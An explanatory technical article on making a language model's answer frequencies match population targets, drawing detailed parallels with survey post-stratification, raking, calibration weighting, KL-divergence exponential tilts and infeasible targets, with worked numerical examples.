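# Matching a model's outputs to population targets: what survey weighting teaches

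## Population targets for a model and weights for a survey sample

A population target is a share or distribution that a developer wants a language model's outputs to match in aggregate. Suppose that 70% of a country's adults answer yes to a poll question and 30% answer no. A model that always answers yes agrees with the majority, but over a thousand conversations it gives a thousand yeses, which would make the country look unanimous. A model that matched the population would answer yes about 700 times and no about 300 times. Survey statisticians have worked on a similar problem since at least 1940. They reweight a sample whose make-up differs from the population's until it agrees with known population figures, and they have a long record of how this goes wrong.

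Real systems come close to the model that always answers yes. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o 200 times to pick one of two options with probabilities of 70% and 30%. It picked the first option all 200 times. When they swapped the percentages, it always picked the other option. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 also gave the same answer in every call, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave its most frequent answer in 77% of calls. Ignorance of public opinion cannot explain these results, because the prompt gave the percentages, and GPT-4o stated the 70/30 split correctly when asked to describe the distribution. Jang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to answer real poll questions as a person with a given demographic profile. They ran each pair of profile and question 50 times, and in 57% of the pairs all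 50 answers were identical.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Reproducing the 70/30 split is only one thing a developer might want from a model on a divisive question. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) formally defines three aims.

Distributional pluralism is the aim that a model gives each answer about as often as a chosen population does. For any question x and any answer y:

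P(model gives y, asked x) ≈ P(a member of the population gives y, asked x)

The target on the right-hand side comes from a survey of finite size, so it has sampling error, as Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*.

Under Overton pluralism, a model covers every reasonable answer in a single response. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a public regards as acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. On the 70/30 question, such a model presents the case for both yes and no in every conversation, and it would do the same if the split were 55/45.

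Steerable pluralism is a model's ability to adopt a requested viewpoint. The model receives a question and an attribute, such as a school of thought or a social group, and its response must reflect that attribute.

Wu and Bodhwani illustrate all three with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton-pluralistic reply presents broad expansion, expansion with exemptions, and the status quo. A steerable model instructed to prioritize access for people with limited mobility reasons from that priority. If 50%, 30% and 20% of the population hold the three positions, respectively, a distributional model gives each position in the same share of its replies.

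One model may be unable to do all of this at once. A model that always lays out both sides never gives a plain yes, so it misses the 70% target. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) made this difference measurable with a prompt that sorts each response into "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Overton pluralism requires "both", whereas distributional pluralism on a yes-or-no poll question requires "yes" and "no" in the right proportions.

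Sorensen and colleagues also list drawbacks of each aim. Someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a bad decision produces false balance. A model that speaks for a broadly defined group may reduce it to a stereotype. Distributional pluralism requires choosing a population, and the right choice is far from obvious for a general-purpose chatbot. For many open-ended questions, nobody has collected response frequencies. A model that matches a population also reproduces a harmful opinion as often as people hold it, which is one reason researchers dispute whether a model should match a population at all. But distributional pluralism is the only one of the three aims that sets a numerical share for each answer, so it is the natural counterpart of survey weighting.

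A model trained on the writing of millions of people can still give much the same answer each time. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, pushes it to produce each response in proportion to how common it is among the writers, while the later stages, which teach it to follow instructions and give answers that raters prefer, do not. They compared models before and after those later stages with survey answers from the United States, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of the gap between two distributions that is zero when they are equal. After the later stages, the distance rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B. One comparison, of GPT-3 models on a personality questionnaire, went the other way, but they advise caution about it because they could not confirm how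 the two versions were related.

Jang and colleagues found a steadier pattern in OLMo-2, a model whose developers have released every training stage. They measured the total variation distance between the model's answers and a target, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. For example, a model that always answers yes is 0.30 from a target of 70% yes and 30% no. Averaged over five stated targets, the distance was 0.24 for the base model and rose at each of three later training stages, reaching 0.44.

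### What a survey weight does

A survey weight is the number by which an analyst multiplies one respondent's answer when adding up the results. The CDC, the US public health agency, describes the weight in its national health survey as the number of people in the population whom one sampled person represents. Analysts start with a base weight, which reflects each person's chance of selection. *Post-stratification or non-response adjustment?* (Kolenikov, 2016) gives the example of a pollster who samples 1,000 of a university's 10,000 bachelor's graduates from 2007, so that each sampled graduate represents ten.

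Base weights would often be enough if everyone in a sample replied, but most people do not. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) reports the response rate at each stage for a survey in August 2026. About 12% of the people whom Pew approached answered a recruitment survey, 74% of those it then invited agreed to join its standing panel, 40% of those who agreed were still active, and 92% of the panelists in the sample completed the questionnaire. Multiplying these rates gives a cumulative response rate of 3%.

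People who answer a survey differ from those who don't. Pew Research Center's *Why and how we're weighting surveys for past presidential vote* lists young people, people who are offline, and people without a four-year degree as less likely to answer. In Kolenikov's example, which uses simulated responses from a sample of 2007 bachelor's graduates, 261 of the 520 women reply but only 153 of the 480 men. Women are therefore 52% of the people contacted and 63% of those who answered. Pollsters also skew some samples deliberately. Pew sampled extra Asian American adults in its August survey to get more precise estimates for them, then used weights to bring them back to their true share.

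Post-stratification is the simplest repair. The analyst divides the respondents into groups that do not overlap, looks up each group's share of the population, and multiplies everyone in a group by the same factor so that the weighted shares agree with the known ones. With equal starting weights, the factor is

weight = group's share of the population ÷ group's share of the sample

*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula to people who label tweets as offensive or harmless. Its simulated population is half type A people, who are less likely to call a tweet offensive, and half type B people, who are more likely to, but two-thirds of the raters are type A. The last column below adds invented answers about a single tweet.

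| Group | Share of population | Share of raters | Weight | Share answering "offensive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.75 | 50% |
| B | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1.5 | 90% |

Suppose a sample has 600 raters of type A and 300 of type B, and 300 of the type A raters and 270 of the type B raters call the tweet offensive. Without weights, that is 570 out of 900, or 63%. With weights of 0.75 for type A and 1.5 for type B, it is 300 × 0.75 + 270 × 1.5 = 630 out of a weighted total of 900, or 70%. If each group's raters are typical of their group, 70% of the whole population would call the tweet offensive.

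The method depends on that condition. Giving type B raters a weight of 1.5 uses their answers to stand in for those of type B people who didn't take part. If the missing people would have answered "offensive" less often than those who took part, the weighted figure is wrong, even though the two groups have the right shares.

### Margins and joint distributions

The example used one characteristic, but real surveys are skewed on several at once, so the form of the population figures matters. A margin is the distribution of one characteristic on its own, such as age. A joint distribution gives the share of the population in every combination of characteristics, such as young people with a degree. The margins can be calculated from the joint distribution, but not the other way round. Suppose half of a population is young and half has a degree. The degree holders might all be young, all be old,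 or be evenly split between the two, and the margins would be the same in each case.

Strictly speaking, post-stratification on several characteristics requires their joint distribution, because each combination of categories is a separate group. Five categories of race, six of age, two of gender, four of education and five of income make 1,200 groups. Kolenikov advises at least 50 respondents in each, which would require at least 60,000 people, compared with the 5,166 in Pew's August survey.

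Pollsters therefore usually match margins, most often by raking, which adjusts the weights to one margin after another until the weighted sample matches all of them. They also match the combinations they consider most important. Pew matches age within gender, education within age, and race within education, among other pairs, but uses single margins for religious affiliation, volunteering and frequency of internet use.

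Matching the margins does not guarantee a match on combinations of the variables. When Kolenikov matched the alumni on graduation year and type of degree separately, the weighted number of 2007 bachelor's graduates came to 9,954, against a true 10,000. The error is small because year and degree did not interact strongly in determining who responded in his simulation, and he warns that the closeness is an artifact of that choice.

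A model's overall answer shares can hide errors in the same way. Wu and Bodhwani construct an example with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that reverses these percentages still produces option A half the time overall, matching the population, but its share for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

### Where a target enters a model

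A developer who has settled on a population can bring the target in at three different places.

A population target can describe the human raters who label examples or compare responses to train a model. If the raters are unrepresentative, the developer can weight them as a pollster weights respondents. Eckman and colleagues did this by rescaling the weights of 0.75 and 1.5 to 1 and 2, then putting each type A label into the training data once and each type B label twice. The target affects the model's outputs only through what the model learns from the raters.

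A developer can state the share of outputs that should have a given feature and train the model towards that share. A feature is any property of an output that someone can count, such as whether it answers yes or whether a generated biography describes a woman. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) uses a related method, which supplies examples instead of a stated number. It gives a model a task description followed by many outputs from the same source, such as answers to a survey, in random order, and trains the model to predict each output. Because the order is random, the model predicts best when it assigns each answer a probability equal to its frequency.

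*The mix of simulated people.* Researchers also ask models to answer as particular people, each described by a short profile or persona, and then add up the answers as if they came from a poll. The target then governs who is in the simulated crowd:

P(yes overall) = sum over groups of (group's share of the personas) × P(yes from that group's personas)

Census figures can fix the first factor in each product, but the second comes from the model. Song and Hong (2026) point out in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* that estimates from a set of one million Korean personas remain biased, even with an exact demographic composition, if the personas in a group answer differently from the real people in it.

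The difference between margins and joint distributions also matters here. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) examined panels of 500 profiles whose generator had drawn each attribute independently from its own margin. A generator that draws age and marital status separately makes widowhood as common at 20 as at 80. Song and Hong's personas come from a pipeline that models many attributes jointly. Each of the 204 combinations of sex, age group and province contains some personas, so post-stratification on the full joint distribution is possible.

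### How the two problems correspond

Weighting raters or personas is ordinary survey weighting with an unusual kind of respondent. Tuning outputs to fixed shares has parts that correspond to those of survey weighting, although nobody assigns weights to individual outputs. In the table, a control total is a known population figure that the weighted sample has to reproduce.

| Survey weighting | Tuning a model's outputs |
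|---|---|
| Respondent | Output |
| Base weight | Probability of the output under the original model |
| Respondent's characteristic, such as age group | Output's feature, such as answering yes |
| Control total | Target share |
| Adjusted weight | Probability of the output under the tuned model |

We need evidence from experiments on tuned models and audits of simulated respondents to tell how far these correspondences hold in practice. Two of the rows already look weak, the first being the row on characteristics. *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2026) stresses that calibration weighting, the general family that includes raking, computes its weights without using anyone's answers. A pollster matches known characteristics, such as age and education, to estimate an unknown opinion. But a developer who tunes a model to answer yes 70% of the time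 sets the opinion share directly, so hitting that target is little evidence of how the model will answer a question that had no target.

The comparison in the base weights row is weaker when the original model almost never gives one of the answers. Post-stratifying the always-yes model on its own answers would require a weight of 0.30 divided by zero for the missing no. In most models the probability is above zero, but it can be extremely small. On some of their stated targets, Jang and colleagues found GPT-4o's first choice ahead of its second by more than 14 nats, a ratio of over a million to one, which is far larger than any weight a pollster has to apply to a respondent.

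## How raking works and why tuning a model to fixed shares is the same problem

Raking matches one margin after another until all of them agree with their targets. *Practical Considerations in Raking Survey Data* (Battaglia, Hoaglin and Frankel, 2009) traces the name to gardening, where a gardener levels a bed by raking it in one direction and then across.

Before the method was used in surveys, J. Kruithof proposed it in 1937 for forecasting telephone traffic, according to *Properties of Kruithof's Projection Method* (Krupp, 1979). Kruithof had a table of past traffic between every pair of points in a network, and forecasts of the total traffic each point would send and receive. He repeatedly scaled the rows and then the columns of the table until its totals matched the forecasts. His paper was in Flemish and drew little attention, and researchers in economics, biophysics, pattern recognition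 and other fields later reinvented the method. The statisticians W. Edwards Deming and Frederick Stephan popularized it in 1940.

### A worked example

Suppose 100 people rate a model's responses. Of the raters, 40 are young with a degree, 20 are young without one, 30 are old with a degree and 10 are old without one. In the population, 40% of people are young and 35% have a degree, but nobody knows the share in each combination of age and education.

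The first step corrects age. There are 60 young raters and the target is 40, so the analyst multiplies each young group by 40/60, or 0.667. There are 40 old raters and the target is 60, so the analyst multiplies each old group by 60/40, or 1.5. The age margin now matches its target, but degree holders add up to 26.7 + 45.0 = 71.7, against a target of 35.

The second step corrects education. It multiplies the weights of degree holders by 35/71.7, or 0.488, and everyone else's by 65/28.3, or 2.294. This fixes the education margin but throws off the age margin, where young people now add up to 43.6. This error is smaller than the original one, and the errors keep shrinking. Degree holders add up to 35.3 after the third step, and young people add up to 40.03 after the fourth.

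| Group | Raters | After step 1 (age) | After step 2 (education) | Limit | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, degree | 40 | 26.7 | 13.0 | 11.8 | 0.30 |
| Young, no degree | 20 | 13.3 | 30.6 | 28.2 | 1.41 |
| Old, degree | 30 | 45.0 | 22.0 | 23.2 | 0.77 |
| Old, no degree | 10 | 15.0 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 3.68 |

Each rater's weight is the limit for their group divided by the number of raters in that group, so one old rater without a degree counts for more than 12 times as much as one young rater with a degree. In the experience of Battaglia and colleagues, real surveys usually need 3 to 10 rounds. They advise adjusting the most important margin last, because the last margin adjusted is the one that matches exactly when the analyst stops.

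One feature of the table never changes. Among the young raters, the odds of having a degree are 40 to 20, or 2. Among the old raters they are 30 to 10, or 3. The ratio of these odds is 2/3, and it is still 2/3 in the limit:

(11.8 × 36.8) ÷ (28.2 × 23.2) ≈ (40 × 10) ÷ (20 × 30) = 2/3

Raking preserves the odds ratio because each factor it applies to a row or column appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, and so cancels. We can therefore check the limit without iterating. If x is the number of young people with a degree, the targets force the other three cells to be 40 − x, 35 − x and 25 + x. Setting the odds ratio to 2/3 gives x² + 225x − 2800 = 0, whose positive solution is 11.82. Brossard and Leuridan (2019) prove in *Iterated proportional fitting procedure and infinite products of stochastic matrices* that when every cell is positive, only one table has the target margins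 and can be reached from the starting table by scaling rows and columns. A table with the target margins and the original odds ratio is therefore the right one.

Raking takes the margins from the population and the association between the characteristics from the sample. In this sample, old raters are more likely than young ones to have a degree, and they remain so after raking. If degrees are more common among the young in the population, the raked table is wrong. For example, the population might be 20% young with a degree, 20% young without, 15% old with and 45% old without. Its margins are the same, 40% young and 35% with a degree, but its odds ratio is 3, and raking would put young people with a degree at 11.8% instead of 20%.

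This can be a strength, depending on what the sample is for. In *The Information in Contingency Tables*, Kullback (1974) counts it as an advantage that the adjusted figures preserve whatever in the observed data the targets do not affect. Kruithof valued a related property he called reversibility, which means that raking the adjusted table back to its old margins recovers the original table exactly.

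### The closest table that meets the targets

Many tables have the target margins, so there must be some sense in which raking picks one of them. The answer involves the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. If q is the starting share of a cell and p its adjusted share, then

KL(p || q) = sum over cells of p × log(p / q)

with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Ireland and Kullback argued in 1968 that raking converges to the table with the smallest KL divergence from the starting table among all those that have the target margins. Their proof had a gap. Csiszar (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, pointed it out and gave a complete proof for any finite table, including one with empty cells, provided that some table meets all the targets without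 filling a cell that was empty at the start.

The raking step for age makes the smallest change to the table, measured by KL divergence, that matches the age target. The KL divergence between the old and new tables splits into a part for the age margin and a part for the education shares within each age group. The age target fixes the first part. The step multiplies every cell in an age group by the same number, which leaves the education shares within that group unchanged, so the second part is zero.

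It is less obvious that a series of smallest steps leads to the smallest change overall. Csiszar showed that KL divergence behaves here like squared distance in Pythagoras' theorem. If p is the closest table to q that meets the targets, and c is any other table that meets them, then

KL(c || q) = KL(c || p) + KL(p || q)

In the example, the raked table p is 0.37 from the sample. The alternative population with an odds ratio of 3 is 0.06 from p and 0.37 + 0.06 = 0.43 from the sample. The distances add this way for every table that meets the targets. Since the distance from p is never negative, no such table can be closer to the sample than p.

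The same identity shows that the divergences of the individual steps add up to the total. The first four are 0.081, 0.289, 0.003 and 0.00002, which already sum to 0.373. Because the total is finite, the steps must shrink towards zero. Each step makes one margin exact, so once the steps barely change the table, all the margins must be nearly exact at once. Csiszar's proof makes this argument precise, then applies the identity again to show that the limit is the closest table.

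### Where the exponential comes from

A pollster can also find the closest table directly, using Lagrange multipliers, the standard method for minimizing something under constraints. Let h(k) be a list of features of case k. In the example, the first feature is 1 for young people and 0 for old people, and the second is 1 for people with a degree and 0 for others. Let h* be the list of their targets, 0.40 and 0.35. The problem is to find the shares p(k) that minimize KL(p || q), given that the average of h under p equals h* and the shares add up to 1.

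The method attaches a multiplier α to each feature target and another, μ, to the total:

sum of p(k) log(p(k)/q(k)) − α · (sum of p(k)h(k) − h*) − μ(sum of p(k) − 1)

The dot means that each feature is multiplied by its own α and the results are added. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to every p(k) is zero:

log(p(k)/q(k)) + 1 − α · h(k) − μ = 0

Solving for p(k), and writing Z for the constant that makes the shares add up to 1, gives

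p(k) = q(k) × exp(α · h(k)) / Z

This is an exponential tilt of the starting distribution. KL divergence is convex in p, so the solution is a minimum.

In the example, α is −0.96 for being young and −1.56 for having a degree. An old rater without a degree has neither feature, so the weight is 1/Z, or 3.68. A young rater with a degree has both, so the weight is 3.68 × exp(−0.96) × exp(−1.56), or 0.30, as before. The exponential turns a sum of features into a product of factors, one for age and one for education. Raking builds up these same factors step by step. Csiszar treated the two forms side by side. Targets for averages of features lead to the exponential, and targets for margins lead to the product of factors.

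### Other distances give other weights

KL divergence is only one way to measure how far weights have moved. Deville and Särndal (1990), in *Calibration Estimators and Generalized Raking Techniques in Survey Sampling*, put raking into a larger family, and the journal version of 1992 became the standard reference on calibration weighting. Case k starts with a base weight d and receives a new weight w. The analyst chooses a function G that penalizes the ratio w/d for departing from 1, and minimizes the sum of d × G(w/d) subject to the weighted totals matching the known ones. By the same use of Lagrange multipliers, the solution always has the form

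w = d × F(u), where u = λ · (features of the case)

Here λ is the list of multipliers, and F is the inverse of the derivative of G, so choosing a distance is the same as choosing F.

| Method | Penalty G(r) on the ratio r = w/d | Factor F(u) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | (r − 1)²/2 | 1 + u |
| Raking | r log r − r + 1 | exp(u) |
| Truncated linear | (r − 1)²/2 between limits L and U, infinite outside | 1 + u, cut off at L and U |

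When the total weight stays the same, the raking penalty sums to a constant multiple of the KL divergence of the new weights from the old ones. Using the divergence of the old weights from the new ones instead gives a factor of 1/(1 − u), and therefore different weights.

A fourth method, called logit, bends the exponential into an S-shaped curve that stays between the limits. Stata's *Calibration*, the manual entry of a widely used statistics package, gives it as

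F(u) = [L(U − 1) + U(1 − L) exp(Au)] ÷ [U − 1 + (1 − L) exp(Au)]

with A = (U − L) ÷ [(1 − L)(U − 1)]. With L at zero and U very large, this is almost the same as raking.

*Optimal Representative Sample Weighting* (Barratt, Angeris and Boyd, 2020) proposes another option, which keeps the KL divergence and adds hard limits on the weights. The three columns of weights below show how much the choice can matter for the 100 raters. All three meet both targets exactly.

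| Group | Raters | Raking | Linear | KL with no weight above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, degree | 40 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.125 |
| Young, no degree | 20 | 1.41 | 1.84 | 1.75 |
| Old, degree | 30 | 0.77 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Old, no degree | 10 | 3.68 | 2.82 | 3.00 |

The linear method avoids the largest weight, but it nearly removes young people with a degree, who fall from 40 to 3.2. The odds ratio between age and education, which raking preserves, drops from 2/3 in the sample to 0.08. Deville and Särndal recount that Deming and Stephan wrote down the linear method's equations in 1940 and recommended raking to solve them, apparently believing that both gave the same answer. *On the Iterative Proportional Fitting Procedure* (Pukelsheim and Simeone, 2009) reports that Stephan published a correction in 1942.

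Linear weights can be negative. If the target for degree holders were 25% instead of 35%, each young rater with a degree would have a weight of −0.08, and the analyst would subtract their answers from the total. Survey statisticians sometimes tolerate negative weights, but they can't be used for a model, because no output can have a negative probability. Raking weights are always positive, though they have no upper limit. Sautory writes in *Calibration Techniques* that France's statistics institute, INSEE, mostly uses the two bounded methods for this reason.

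Deville and Särndal also proved that in large samples all the methods in their family give estimates with about the same variance. The proof assumes that the sample's own totals approach the population's as the sample grows, so the corrections are small, u is close to zero, and every F(u) is close to 1 + u. The raters in the example and a model that nearly always gives the same answer are both far from their targets, so the choice of distance may still matter for them.

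### The same problem for a generative model

Now replace the raters with a language model's possible outputs. The starting share of output x is its probability under the original model, base(x), while h(x) lists its features and h* holds the target shares. The developer wants the model that meets the targets while changing as little else as possible:

minimize KL(p || base) subject to E_p[h(x)] = h*

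where E_p means the average over outputs drawn from p. Nothing in the Lagrange derivation depended on the cases being people, so the solution is the same:

p(x) = base(x) × exp(α · h(x)) / Z

Two machine learning papers state this as a theorem. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) show that if any distribution over texts meets the targets, exactly one such distribution is closest to the base model, and exponential tilts can approximate it arbitrarily closely. In their example, all texts must be about sports and half must mention a female character. The 100% target can only be approximated, because any finite α leaves some probability on texts about other subjects. In *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025) prove that a finite α exists whenever the targets lie strictly inside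 the range that reweighting the base model can reach. Both papers build on the work of Csiszár, who also proved the convergence of raking.

Suppose a base model answers a question with yes 95% of the time, and the target is 70%. The tilt multiplies the probability of every yes response by 0.70/0.95, or 0.74, and the probability of every no response by 0.30/0.05, or 6. This is post-stratification with two groups. The wording, length and reasoning of the responses keep the same relative frequencies within each group, so the sixfold increase also applies to traits of the no responses that the developer didn't target. For example, if a third of the original noes were rude, rude noes would rise from 1.7% of all responses to 10%.

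The four-cell example also applies to a model. Suppose each output answers yes or no and may or may not mention cost. "Answers yes" replaces "young", and "mentions cost" replaces "has a degree". If 40% of the outputs answer yes and mention cost before tuning, and the other starting shares follow the table, the tuned shares are 11.8%, 28.2%, 23.2% and 36.8%. The association between the answer and the mention of cost comes from the base model.

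A theorem that some α exists does not supply its value. Nobody can average over every possible text, so Khalifa and colleagues and Smith and colleagues both draw a sample of outputs from the base model. They give each output a weight proportional to exp(α · h(x)) and look for the α at which the weighted average of the features equals the target. This is exactly what a pollster does when calibrating a sample with equal base weights under the KL distance. Smith and colleagues find α by maximizing

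α · h* − log(average of exp(α · h(x)) over the sample)

whose slope is zero when the weighted sample meets the targets. Barratt and colleagues show that raking climbs the same kind of function, adjusting the multipliers for one margin at a time while holding the others still.

The parallel also holds when an analyst is willing to miss some targets slightly. INSEE sometimes minimizes the sum of two penalties, one for missing the known totals and one for changing the weights. Sautory describes a survey of young adults in France that matched the age distribution of each sex exactly but matched figures such as the number of university students only approximately, because the administrative sources defined them a little differently. Smith and colleagues offer a training objective of the same form, the squared error on the targets plus a multiple of the KL divergence. Its ideal solution is still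 an exponential tilt of the base model, with a slightly different α.

### Reward tuning with a reward that the targets determine

Developers commonly tune models by reinforcement learning, in which a reward r(x) scores each output and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. They often add a KL penalty, which keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point. With β as the strength of the penalty, training tries to maximize

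E_p[r(x)] − β × KL(p || base)

Let p_r(x) = base(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z. Substituting this into the objective and rearranging gives

β log Z − β × KL(p || p_r)

The first term doesn't depend on p. The second is largest when the KL divergence is zero, which happens only when p equals p_r. The best possible model is therefore p_r, which is another exponential tilt. It is the same tilt as in the previous section if r(x)/β equals α · h(x). Smith and colleagues use this equivalence to turn a set of target shares into an ordinary reward-tuning problem.

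In ordinary reward tuning, the developer picks a reward or learns one from human ratings, and the share of yeses follows from that reward. With a population target, the developer picks the share and solves for the reward. For the model that starts at 95% yes, with β equal to 1, a reward of −1 for each yes would lower the share to 87%, and a reward of −3 would lower it to 49%. The reward that gives 70% is −2.10.

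That value is right only for that starting point. If a model says yes 80% of the time, the same reward would bring the share down to 33%. The reward corrects for the gap between one model and one target. It doesn't measure how good a yes is, just as a weight of 3.68 for old people without a degree doesn't measure how good their opinions are.

The formula also shows how a reward can turn a majority into near-unanimity. Suppose a base model already matches the population at 70% yes, and raters' preferences produce a reward one point higher for yes than for no. If β is 0.1, the tilt multiplies the odds of yes by exp(10), or about 22,000, and the tuned model outputs yes more than 99.99% of the time. This may contribute to the loss of variety that Sorensen and colleagues and Jang and colleagues measured after the later stages of training, although those stages involve much more than a single reward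 for a single answer.

### Where the two problems differ

Raking and tuning a model to fixed shares are the same optimization problem, but a real model may not reach the solution. A pollster can give each respondent any weight, because the weights are just a column in a data file. But a developer can change a model's probabilities only through its parameters, and there may be no setting that produces the exact tilt. Smith and colleagues expect the best available model to come close if the class of models is flexible enough.

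Even a developer who knows α cannot draw outputs directly from the tilted distribution. Khalifa and colleagues point out that the formula gives the relative probability of any two complete texts but no way to generate one. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To follow the tilt exactly, it would have to adjust each token's probability by the average of exp(α · h(x)) over every way the text could continue. Developers therefore train a model to approximate the tilt, but training can change how the model phrases its yeses as well as how often it gives them. Exact reweighting would leave the phrasing of those yeses unchanged, just as survey weights never change what a respondent said. The surviving odds ratio and Kruithof's reversibility are properties of the exact tilt, so a developer has to test whether a trained model shares them.

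Models also have an advantage over samples. Weighting can only change how much each respondent counts, so a group with no respondents stays empty whatever the weights. A model can produce texts that haven't been sampled yet, so an answer missing from 1,000 outputs may still have a positive probability that training can raise, though this helps less when the answer is extremely rare. At a gap of 14 nats, like those that Jang and colleagues found, an exact tilt to 30% noes exists and would multiply their probability by about 360,000. But a developer who tried to solve for that tilt from 1,000 outputs would almost certainly have no noes to weight.

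The last difference is that a survey has one population table, while a model has a separate distribution of answers for each prompt. A target for the average over prompts doesn't set the share for each one. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and the base model says yes to the first 90% of the time and to the second 50% of the time. If the target is 50% yes overall, the solution with the smallest KL divergence from the base model uses the same α for both prompts and divides the odds of yes by three. The shares become 75% and 25%, which average 50%, but the second prompt was already at 50% before tuning.

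Distributional pluralism requires a match on each question, so each prompt needs its own target and its own α. Here, α would be −2.20 for the first prompt and zero for the second. The formula gives no α for a third prompt without a target. The model's answers to that prompt will depend on how training on the other two changed the parameters that all prompts share, an effect with no counterpart in survey weighting.

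## What happens when the targets cannot all be met

Raking reaches the closest table only if some reweighting of the sample meets every target. When none does, the targets are infeasible, and the final weights depend on the method and when it stops.

### Where the conflicts come from

Some targets contradict each other whatever the sample looks like. Pollsters often take control totals from several sources, and Battaglia and colleagues warn that all of them must add up to the same population. If the age groups sum to 180 million people and the education groups to 178 million, the total weight switches between the two figures at every step. Converting the totals to shares fixes this, but the shares may also differ between sources. Suppose one source gives the size of every combination of age and education, which implies that 35% of people have a degree, while another puts degree holders at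 38%. No sample can match both. Differences in measurement are a common cause. A telephone survey may ask about household income in a single question, while the source of the control totals adds up separate answers about wages, benefits and interest.

Other conflicts arise because the sample has an empty cell. If it contains no old people without a degree, weighting cannot add them, so old people with a degree have to meet the whole target for old people, and younger people without a degree have to meet the whole target for people without a degree.

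Conflicts also become more likely as more margins are added, since the same weights have to satisfy more equations and finer categories leave more cells empty. Limits on the weights increase the risk further. Of the 100 raters in the earlier example, 30 had no degree, against a target of 65. If no weight could exceed 2, the weights of those 30 raters would add up to at most 60.

All of this happened in the 2014 National Survey on Drug Use and Health, a US government survey. *Optimization of Survey Weights under a Large Number of Conflicting Constraints* (Williams and Savitsky, 2019) examines the survey's final weighting step for New England, which had 5,791 respondents. The survey's statisticians proposed 267 control totals, covering combinations as fine as age by race within each state, but had to merge or drop categories until 196 remained. The published weights missed 105 of the original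 267 targets, of which 83 involved race and 22 involved Hispanic origin. Within states, the weights missed all 50 targets for age by race but none of the 25 for age by gender.

Raking can fail on small samples even when there are only a few margins. Kim (2026), in *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*, repeatedly drew small samples from a Korean media survey and raked each one to the survey's margins for sex, seven age bands and education. Raking failed to satisfy the margins in 13.5% of draws with about 50 respondents, about 1% with 100, and practically none with 200 or more. When Kim removed everyone in one combination of sex and age from the samples of about 50, the failure rate rose to 24.9%.

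### Fast convergence, slow convergence and endless alternation

Brossard and Leuridan prove that raking to two margins can end in three ways, and illustrate each with a four-cell table. The cases below restate their examples for a sample of 400 raters, of whom 200 are young with a degree, 100 are young without one, 100 are old with a degree, and none are old without one. Only the targets differ between cases.

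| Target for old / for no degree | Outcome | Young, degree | Young, no degree | Old, degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 and 1/3 | Fast convergence | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | Slow convergence | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2/3 and 2/3 | Alternation, after an age step | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2/3 and 2/3 | Alternation, after an education step | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

With targets of one third, the empty cell causes no problem. Young people with a degree start at 50% of the sample, fall to 44.4% after the first step and 38.1% after the second, and approach 33.3%. Each step removes roughly half of the remaining error. In general, the error shrinks by at least a constant factor each step whenever some table meets the targets without emptying any occupied cell.

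When both targets are one half, a solution still exists, but it must give young people with a degree a weight of zero, although they are half of the raters. Every old rater has a degree, so the old half of the weighted sample already contains all the degree holders that the target allows. Raking multiplies weights only by positive numbers, so it approaches zero without reaching it. After n steps, the group's share is 1/(2n + 1), which is 4.8% after 10 steps and 0.5% after 100. An analyst who accepts a small error in the margins will stop with a table that looks nearly right and 200 raters whose answers hardly count.

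Targets of two thirds are impossible to meet. If two thirds of a population are old and two thirds have no degree, at least one third must be both, and the sample has nobody who is both. The first age step gives old raters their two thirds, and the education step that follows takes much of it away again:

| Step | Old | No degree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (age) | 66.7% | 11.1% |
| 2 (education) | 25.0% | 66.7% |
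| 3 (age) | 66.7% | 29.6% |
| 4 (education) | 31.6% | 66.7% |
| Limit after age steps | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Limit after education steps | 33.3% | 66.7% |

Gietl and Reffel proved in 2013 that the tables after every odd step converge, as do those after every even step. Brossard and Leuridan then worked out what the two limits are. Each meets one margin exactly. It also misses the other margin by as little as the sample allows, measured by KL divergence, as Baradat and Ventre (2022), in *Convergence of the Sinkhorn algorithm when the Schrödinger problem has no solution*, show. (The Sinkhorn algorithm is another name for raking.)

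The same two tables appear whether the analyst begins with age or with education, so the result depends only on which step comes last. That choice can change an estimate a great deal. Suppose that 90% of young raters without a degree find a response helpful, compared with 30% of old raters with a degree. The estimate for the population is 50% if the analyst stops after an age step, and 70% if the analyst stops one step later, after adjusting for education.

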